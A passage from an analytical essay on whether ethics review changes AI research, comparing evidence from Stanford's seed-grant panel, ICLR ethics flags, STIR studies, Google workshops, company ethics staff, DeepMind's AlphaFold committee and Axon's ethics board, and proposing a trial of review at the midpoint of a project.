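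The study also leaves out the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. The conference required changes to some of these before publishing them. The 17% therefore applies only to papers over which reviewers no longer had influence, and the figure for papers still under review could be higher.

The 17% figure could also overstate the effect of flagging, because authors normally improve a paper between submissions and some of the 76 would have added a safety evaluation without any flag. Nishi and colleagues didn't trace a comparison group of unflagged papers, so that number is unknown.

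An unchanged paper is not always a failure, because reviewers make mistakes. Of the 25 cases that the team read closely, six involved practices that the researchers had apparently been following before the flag, so leaving the method alone was presumably right.

Unreliable flags would make a comparison group easier to find. Because flagging depends a good deal on luck, many unflagged rejected papers must have the same problems as the flagged ones. Researchers could trace a few hundred of those and code them in the same way. If 10% of them dealt with the problem unprompted, flagging would account for about seven of the 17 percentage points.

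### What Nishi and colleagues recommend

Their main proposal is that authors who resubmit a paper should have to disclose, in confidence, any earlier ethics flag. They would state the type of concern and whether they changed the research or dispute the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would then reassess the concern, but the ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see any of the earlier review.

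This rule directly addresses the disappearing concessions, and the right to dispute a flag protects authors whose papers were flagged without good reason. But it depends on authors being honest and on all rival conferences adopting it. It may also give reviewers too little information. If the ethics reviewer learns only that the hospital group's paper was once flagged for discrimination, she won't know that the group promised a particular test. Asking authors to list what they had offered to do would fix that.

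The second proposal is an early ethics submission, before the full paper, so that reviewers could comment on data collection and experimental design. This would resemble Stanford's review, except that conferences could withhold only the right to submit. A team that missed the early stage could send its paper elsewhere, and many teams don't know at the start which conference they will aim for.

Finally, Nishi and colleagues want conferences to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, so that authors find it harder to dismiss criticism as a misunderstanding. This is probably the easiest change to make, but conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers.

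### Why 58% and 17% can't be compared

The two figures don't necessarily show that early review is more than three times as effective as late review. Which figure the funder uses affects whether a review is worth paying for. The invented calculation for the hospital project assumed a 50% chance that the team would act on a review in month nine. At 58%, that review would be worth about €12,600, roughly twice its cost of €6,000. At 17%, it would be worth about €3,700, and the funder should skip it.

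But most of the gap could come from how the two teams counted. Stanford's researchers decided for themselves whether the review had influenced them, and a new way of describing the project could count. At ICLR, outsiders compared documents and ignored new descriptions. Applying each study's standard to the other brings the results much closer. Authors changed the wording or the research in 51% of the ICLR pairs, compared with 58% at Stanford. Four of Stanford's 16 interviewees (25%) could name a concrete change, compared with 17% at ICLR.

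Even these adjusted figures are uncertain. The 25% comes from only 16 interviewees, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The 51% depends on the assumption that authors who added a paragraph about harm did so because of the flag.

The projects also differed. Stanford's survey covered all kinds of seed-grant projects, including those that the panel had few worries about, which may have needed no changes. In the ICLR sample, at least one reviewer thought each paper raised an ethical problem. Other things being equal, this should make the ICLR figure higher, so the difference in timing might matter more than the adjusted figures suggest.

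The two groups' circumstances also differed. Stanford's researchers had just won a grant, and HAI would not release it until they had satisfied the panel. The ICLR authors had just had their papers rejected, or had withdrawn them, and had no obligation to the reviewers. If the early review did have more effect, it could be because the design was still easy to change, because the panel controlled the money, or because people are more receptive to advice after a success. Neither study can separate these explanations, and they lead to different policies. If the money explains the effect, a funder could get similar results by holding back a later payment.

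### Evidence on review during the project

Both studies concern a single review, so neither tests continuous assessment or staged checkpoints. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of repeated or mid-project ethical assessment in AI research. The nearest evidence comes mostly from other sciences.

Much of the evidence on whether review changes research comes from a method called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and regularly discusses an upcoming decision with a researcher. They cover what the decision is, what affects it, what the alternatives are and what would probably follow from each. The visitor asks questions and is supposed not to suggest answers.

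*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes 20 such studies by ten doctoral students, each of whom worked in two comparable laboratories in different places. By the end, the project had run 30 studies in 13 countries, according to the grant record on Grantome. One laboratory director told a student at the outset that his group didn't really make decisions. Later, a participant in the same study exclaimed at the end of one exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston say this change of view was fairly typical.

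Recognizing that they are making choices is a real gain for researchers, because otherwise they won't look for better ones. However, both laboratories in each pair took part in the dialogues, so the paired design can show how the method works in different places but not what would have happened without it.

The most recent study of this kind, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026), followed early-career researchers on a large German COVID-19 project through 12 weekly sessions, with the same interview questions before and after. One of the five participants dropped out after five weeks for lack of time.

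The four who finished talked differently about their work by the end. One had first named project partners and companies as stakeholders, and later added anyone who uses public spaces. Another had thought talking to the public took time away from the laboratory, but by week 12 was planning an exhibit for an open day. Two made changes closer to the research itself. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper so that more people could use it, and the other redistributed money within a research group.

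These changes are modest, and only the cheaper product has much to do with who might benefit or lose. There was no comparison group, and three months of working on COVID-19 might have made anyone think harder about the public. The participants also answered the same questions twice, after a dozen conversations with an interviewer whose interests they knew. The study shows that busy researchers will mostly keep up weekly sessions and that such sessions can lead to a different decision, but it can't show how often that happens.

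The only comparable test with AI developers examined a tool instead of a reviewer. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) tested RESOLVEDD, a business ethics method for working through moral problems, on people building AI systems. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they weren't using the tool out of personal interest. This is encouraging for compulsory assessment, though developers can feel more responsible without changing the systems they build.

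### A trial of mid-project review

A funder could fill this gap with a randomised trial. It should use projects that have already passed an up-front review, so that the trial measures what a second review adds. Staff would record each team's main design choices when the grants begin. For the hospital group, these would include the prediction target, the fields of the record, the patient groups it plans to test and its release plans.

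In month nine, reviewers would read every project's current plans and early results and write down any concerns. After the reviewers finished, the funder would randomly choose half of the teams to receive their comments. Those teams would have to answer the comments before the next payment. The funder would seal the comments on the other half until those projects had ended.

The sealed comments would provide the comparison missing from the ICLR study. At the end, people who didn't know which teams had received comments would read each team's final paper, code and release terms and judge whether the team had dealt with the concern. They could use Nishi and colleagues' five categories. Suppose that 40% of the teams that received comments changed their methods or procedures, compared with 25% of the other teams. The review would then have changed the research in about 15% of cases, but a survey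 of only the teams that received comments would have made it look much more effective.

The funder would also know which projects had stopped and could ask why, so an abandoned project would count as a result. The assessors should also check whether the changes helped. In the hospital project, they could measure whether the model's accuracy for patients with sparse records had moved closer to its accuracy for everyone else.

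Sealing a warning is the hardest part to justify. If a reviewer noticed that a team was about to expose patients' names, it would be wrong to keep quiet for two years for the sake of a trial. The rules would have to require reviewers to report any concern about serious or imminent harm immediately, and the trial would exclude the project concerned. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about the most serious problems, which may be the ones that teams are most willing to fix.

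Teams in the same department would probably talk to one another, and a team that knew it was in a trial might take more care than usual. Both would make the review look less effective than it is. Drawing lots by department instead of by project would reduce the first problem, but the funder would need more projects.

If 17% of teams fixed a problem unprompted and the review doubled that to 34%, a trial would need about 100 projects with a concern in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HAI awards about 25 seed grants a year, so it would need at least eight years to find that many, and its projects are too short for a review in month nine. Horizon Europe would suit the trial better because it funds far more AI projects, many of them lasting several years, and can already suspend payments.

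## Who should assess, an independent board or someone on the team?

Anyone running a trial of mid-project review would have to choose the reviewers, and the choice could change the result. An ethicist who works with the hospital group every week would probably know in month seven that the model does badly for patients with sparse records. An outside board might hear about it in month nine, if the group mentioned it. But the board doesn't depend on the group's goodwill, and it can insist on an answer if it controls a payment.

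An assessor on the team should know the project well and be able to assess it at the right time, while an outside board should be independent and able to refuse a project. In practice, assessors on the team often join late, and many independent boards have no power.

### Ethics teams in American research consortia

Some American funders require AI projects to include ethicists. Two large, federally funded biomedical AI consortia won their grants under calls with this requirement, one of which asked for a module on "ethical and trustworthy AI". Each consortium has an ethics group at its coordinating centre and ethics teams on its projects, which are at different institutions. This looks like embedded ethics on a larger scale than in Munich.

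Researchers who studied the two consortia read their funding documents and interviewed 17 people for about an hour each. Eight interviewees had expertise in ethics or bioethics, five in computer science or informatics, and one was a programme officer at a funding agency. They described ethics teams that belonged to the projects but had little influence over them.

One reason was that nobody had settled what the teams were for. The funder wanted "ethically sourced" data, but an ethicist told the interviewers that no one knew what that meant. Some data scientists believed that removing bias from an algorithm was already doing ethics. A bioethicist wanted to ask who had a say in collecting the data and who might suffer from its use. The bioethicist had also heard people at the lead institution argue that clinical records without identifying details weren't human data. On that view, the hospital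 group's ethicist would have nothing to say about its records.

Money mattered more, because the funder tied continued payments to data-collection milestones. Project leaders therefore had much more reason to meet the milestones than to wait for the ethicists. Funds for ethics work often came too late for the teams to form. One team planned a community advisory council to comment on data collection, but had no budget for it until a year later, when collection had already begun. Another interviewee wanted the consortium to consider smart contracts, programs that can enforce conditions on the use of data. The project leader ruled them out because he or she had promised the funder completely open data. The hospital group's promise of a readmission model could have the same effect.

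When some of the original ethics teams scored low in grant review, the funder replaced them with higher-scoring teams from proposals it had rejected. The new teams joined projects they had not helped design, and some interviewees described distrust and even hostility. Other ethicists held office hours, but one reported that the few visitors mostly had technical questions.

Being close to the project still had some value. One ethics team learned that the consortium was about to release data that raised a privacy problem, and wrote a statement about it. An outside board that met twice a year might well have missed the problem. But the funder didn't count the statement as a deliverable, so the ethicists had to take the time from work that did count. Ethics teams also did better where the project leader was committed to hearing them.

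Two consortia can't represent all AI research, and most of the complaints came from people who did ethics work. A project leader might describe the same meetings differently. But the late budgets and replaced teams are harder to attribute to wounded pride, and the programme officer confirmed the replacements.

An ethicist whose salary comes from grants can also lose funding for political reasons. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated grants focused on subjects such as health equity and workforce diversity, including some AI ethics projects. A panel of professors, like Stanford's, would probably be less vulnerable to such cuts because its members have other jobs.

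### Workshops with engineers at Google

A company can have ethicists work with its engineers without putting an ethicist on every team. Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators at Google ran more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the workshops ran and why some went badly.

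Teams volunteer, usually because a manager or member suggests it. A facilitator talks to that person about the project and then writes a "technomoral scenario", a story that places the team's technology in a future where its ethical effects are hard to ignore. The workshop takes a day or two. Participants first play people with a stake in the technology. In the hospital group, an engineer might play the patient who was too ill to travel and who appears in the data as a success. The team then discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects and what remains uncertain. Finally, it writes "Responsibility Objectives", specific commitments that go into its ordinary planning documents.

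The facilitators can't stop a project, so their influence depends on whether the engineers take them seriously. Lange and colleagues list 24 ways to lose the engineers' trust, drawn from workshop records, interviews and observation of ten sessions. Some scenarios were set so far in the future that the team didn't recognise its own product. In one workshop, a facilitator made a mistake about the system's architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a colleague who knew the subject corrected it and showed that the ethical point still held. In another, a senior manager used the ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made, while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators started collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging the manager.

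Lange and colleagues derive nine design principles from these failures. They include tailoring the scenario to the project, using facilitators who between them know both ethics and the technology, and sharing speaking time among participants. The principle most relevant to changing the work is to put the results into documents the team already uses. Teams that did this kept discussing their commitments afterwards, whereas workshops that ended in general conversation typically had little lasting effect. Written commitments can still lapse. One team shelved its objectives after a company restructuring changed its project, although its internal website about the ethical issues stayed in use.

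Lange and colleagues all worked for Google or Google DeepMind at some point during the research, and three of them own shares in the parent company as part of their pay. They acknowledge that they didn't measure outcomes and can't rule out a bias in their own favour. Their list of 24 failures doesn't look promotional, but it mostly concerns whether engineers engaged with the workshop, which they could do without changing the product.

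They also describe a drawback of working closely with a team, which applies beyond Google. Facilitators win engineers over partly by showing that ethics serves the team's goals. Facilitators who do this too well may lose the ability to question those goals. In the hospital group, an ethicist who has spent a year explaining how fairness testing will improve the readmission model may find it awkward to say that the group shouldn't be predicting readmission.

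Compulsory workshops would reach the teams that most need them, and Bernstein and colleagues made Stanford's review mandatory for the same reason. Lange and colleagues made their workshops voluntary because engineers become defensive when they feel judged. Some arrived suspicious after disappointing mandatory ethics training or review. Both arguments are reasonable, but a voluntary workshop is a poor safeguard against a team that doesn't want one. Even willing teams tended to postpone when a deadline was near, which was when the discussion mattered most.

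### Ethics staff who arrive before a launch

Companies also employ people whose full-time job is to find and reduce the harms of AI products. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 Americans who had done this work, mostly as employees, at eight technology companies. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, so they cover the early rush to build generative AI into products.

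One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major product shortly before its launch. The scientist was told, "You have 3 months before we ship," and that whatever they found or thought wouldn't matter. Another interviewee found that most product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end, so the interviewee had stopped recommending slow remedies such as collecting new data. The hospital group would need to collect new data to fix its flaw with sparse records.

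The ethics staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because a measurement doesn't disrupt the product team's plans. One team added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing system, but a participant pointed out that this didn't make anyone act on it. Many interviewees accepted this arrangement because they saw their job as supplying information and thought product managers were the right people to weigh it.

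They had more influence when someone with authority supported them. Some companies required documents and sign-off before release, and interviewees there could demand essential changes. Senior managers sometimes took their side, and a public scandal could briefly let them act freely. Legal requirements were the most effective source of influence. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any number of unhappy executives.

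Relying on the law leaves out harms that aren't illegal. Another interviewee said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and skipping it posed no legal risk in the near future. Work that would help only a small group of users was also hard to justify. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release.

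The interviewees hoped that regulation would widen this narrow remit. The EU AI Act has since given company ethics staff a law to cite, but because of its research exemptions, it gives them little influence while a team is still choosing what to build. The jobs were also insecure. Several interviewees had been laid off before the study began or lost their jobs after the interview.

### Review committees inside companies

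An internal committee makes objections a regular agenda item. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013, which the founders of Stanford's programme drew on. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk on how Microsoft Research built its submission system, Tsai (2015) noted that industry laboratories don't face the same requirements as universities and may have no ethics review process.

According to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*, the programme offers guidance, training and reviews to Microsoft teams doing academic research with people or their data. Its institutional review board has been registered with the US government since 2017. This makes it more formal than most company committees, but it covers academic research, so a product team elsewhere in Microsoft could build a readmission model without going to the board. Microsoft's description doesn't include how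 many studies the board has changed or refused.

The programme also publishes questions for researchers about the possible effects of using a particular dataset. The hospital group could work through them in an afternoon and might notice the patients who never came back, but it wouldn't have to show anyone its answers.

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), written by DeepMind staff, describes a company review committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy specialists. They could suggest changing or slowing a line of research, or seek external advice on a project.

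The company's main example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. While preparing for an international test of such systems in 2020, DeepMind realised how useful AlphaFold might be and consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity and human rights. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to publish them with clear labels so that biologists could see which parts to trust. The experts also thought that AlphaFold wouldn't make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many argued for free access. The committee then endorsed a plan that included open code, a public database and partnerships on neglected diseases.

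The advice about uncertain predictions turned out well. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, discussed the decision in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), which explains that low confidence is a good indicator that a protein has no fixed shape. The outside advice changed what the public received, and it came early enough to do so because the company hadn't yet decided how to release the system.

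But this was an easy test of the committee, because the experts mostly recommended more openness, which suited a company that wanted scientists to use its work. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give no example of a project that the committee stopped, so we can't tell from their account what would happen if the committee objected to something the company badly wanted to do.

### Outside councils at Google and Axon

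Google tried an outside council in 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced eight members on 26 March, including a philosopher, a privacy economist and the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were to meet four times that year, discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition and publish a summary. Within a week, one of the eight had declined the invitation and Google staff had started a petition against another, according to Time. Google ended the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met.

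Google chose the members itself, and they would have had no power over its products. The episode also shows that independence from the company isn't enough if the people concerned don't accept the choice of members.

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board much longer. The board was purely advisory, but Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits its influence with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. Members also saw ideas before the public did, which let them warn legislators and the police about what was coming.

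In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of Taser-armed drones, which officers would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial but, knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, specified the controls it would need. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. Board members had pleaded with the company to pull back. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

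Nine of the 12 board members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Smith had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety. The resignations and the bad publicity came at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to Axon's decision, but resigning seems to have achieved more than the vote.

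The effect only partly lasted. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025 it began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. About 50 officers wore cameras that could recognise some 7,000 people on police watch lists, though the officers didn't see the matches during the trial. Smith called it "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evidence. Alberta's privacy commissioner received an assessment of the project on the day Axon and the police announced it, and her office was still reviewing the assessment after the cameras went live.

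Axon's board delayed facial recognition by about six years, a substantial result for a board that could only give advice. But the company did not have to show a new board that the old objections no longer applied.

### What the influential assessors had

The table compares these assessors with Stanford's panel. It leaves out Microsoft's board, because the company hasn't said what it changed.

| Assessor | What it could withhold | When it saw the work | What changed |
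|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | The grant | Before the money arrived | 58% of survey respondents reported an influence on their design |
| Consortium ethics teams | Nothing | Sometimes after data collection began | Little in the research design |
| Google's workshop facilitators | Nothing | When a team invited them | Commitments in some teams' plans |
| Company ethics staff in 2023 | Release, at some companies | Often close to launch | Some fixes and limits before release |
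| DeepMind's committee and outside experts | Perhaps its endorsement | Before release | Uncertain predictions stayed in |
| Google's external council | Nothing | Apparently never | Nothing |
| Axon's board | Only its members' cooperation | Before some decisions | No facial recognition until 2025 |

We know about most of these cases because someone, often a participant, wrote about them, so they can't show how often each arrangement works. They suggest that an assessor's influence depends more on whether the team needs something from her than on whether she is part of it. Company ethics staff were insiders, but they had the most influence when they could rely on the authority of a lawyer or a release procedure. AlphaFold and Axon's early decisions are exceptions, since the companies involved followed advice they could have ignored. In AlphaFold's case, following the advice required little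 sacrifice, and Axon may have wanted the credibility.

Early access helped only where the decision was still open. DeepMind's experts came in too late to influence AlphaFold's design but early enough to influence its release. Several of the consortium ethicists joined their projects near the start but missed the decisions about data because their funding hadn't arrived. The hospital group would gain little from naming an ethicist in the proposal if her salary began in month twelve.

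The ethicist's budget would also have to be separate. A project leader who controls her pay can delay her work without refusing it. A funder could prevent this by paying her directly and tying one of the project's milestones to her work, so that late ethics work would have the same consequences for the leader as late data.

The duty to answer the assessors takes the least effort of these conditions and is the easiest to leave out. Stanford's researchers had to reply to the panel before HAI released the grant. Axon had promised to consult its board, but when it broke the promise, the only sanction left to the members was to resign. As outsiders, they could do that without losing their main jobs, unlike company ethics staff, but they could do it only once.

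### Combining an insider with an outside board

The rule for deciding whether a review is worth doing helps explain why an insider and an independent board work better together. An insider mainly raises p, the chance of finding a new concern, and a board that can withhold something from the team mainly raises a, the chance that the team acts on a concern. Because the rule multiplies p by a, a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other.

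Suppose again that the hospital project is in month nine, when fixing the flaw would avoid €87,000 of harm, and that each assessor's time costs €6,000. These chances are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Assessor | p | a | Value of the review | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist on the team | 40% | 25% | €8,700 | €2,700 |
| Outside board | 15% | 60% | €7,830 | €1,830 |
| Ethicist who can refer a dispute to the board | 40% | 60% | €20,880 | €8,880 |

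The combination looks much the best, but it assumes that the engineers keep confiding in someone who can report them. McLennan and colleagues gave up any power over developers because they doubted this. If the engineers became so guarded that the ethicist's chance of spotting the problem fell from 40% to 20%, the review would be worth €10,440, less than its €12,000 cost. With these figures, the combination beats an ethicist with no one to report to only if her chance stays above about 28%.

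Whether the referral is worth having could therefore depend on how the group sets it up. The ethicist could agree to keep early doubts and half-finished results within the team, and to go to the board only if the group had heard a specific concern, had time to respond and decided to do nothing. She would show the group what she planned to send. The board would then ask the lead researcher for a written answer before the next payment. Engineers would still have some reason to be careful around her, but less than if she could report anything she overheard.

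The ethicist on the team and the independent assessor should be different people, a separation reflected in Horizon Europe's rules on independent advisers. The Munich method encourages ethicists to publish with the engineers, which gives them a stake in the paper's success. This stake matters less if someone else decides whether the project has dealt with their concerns.

A small project can't pay for all this. One of HAI's $75,000 seed grants wouldn't cover a full-time ethicist for a year, let alone a board. A university could share one ethicist among ten such projects, but she would have only about half a day a week for each and would be more likely to miss whatever the engineers didn't think to mention.
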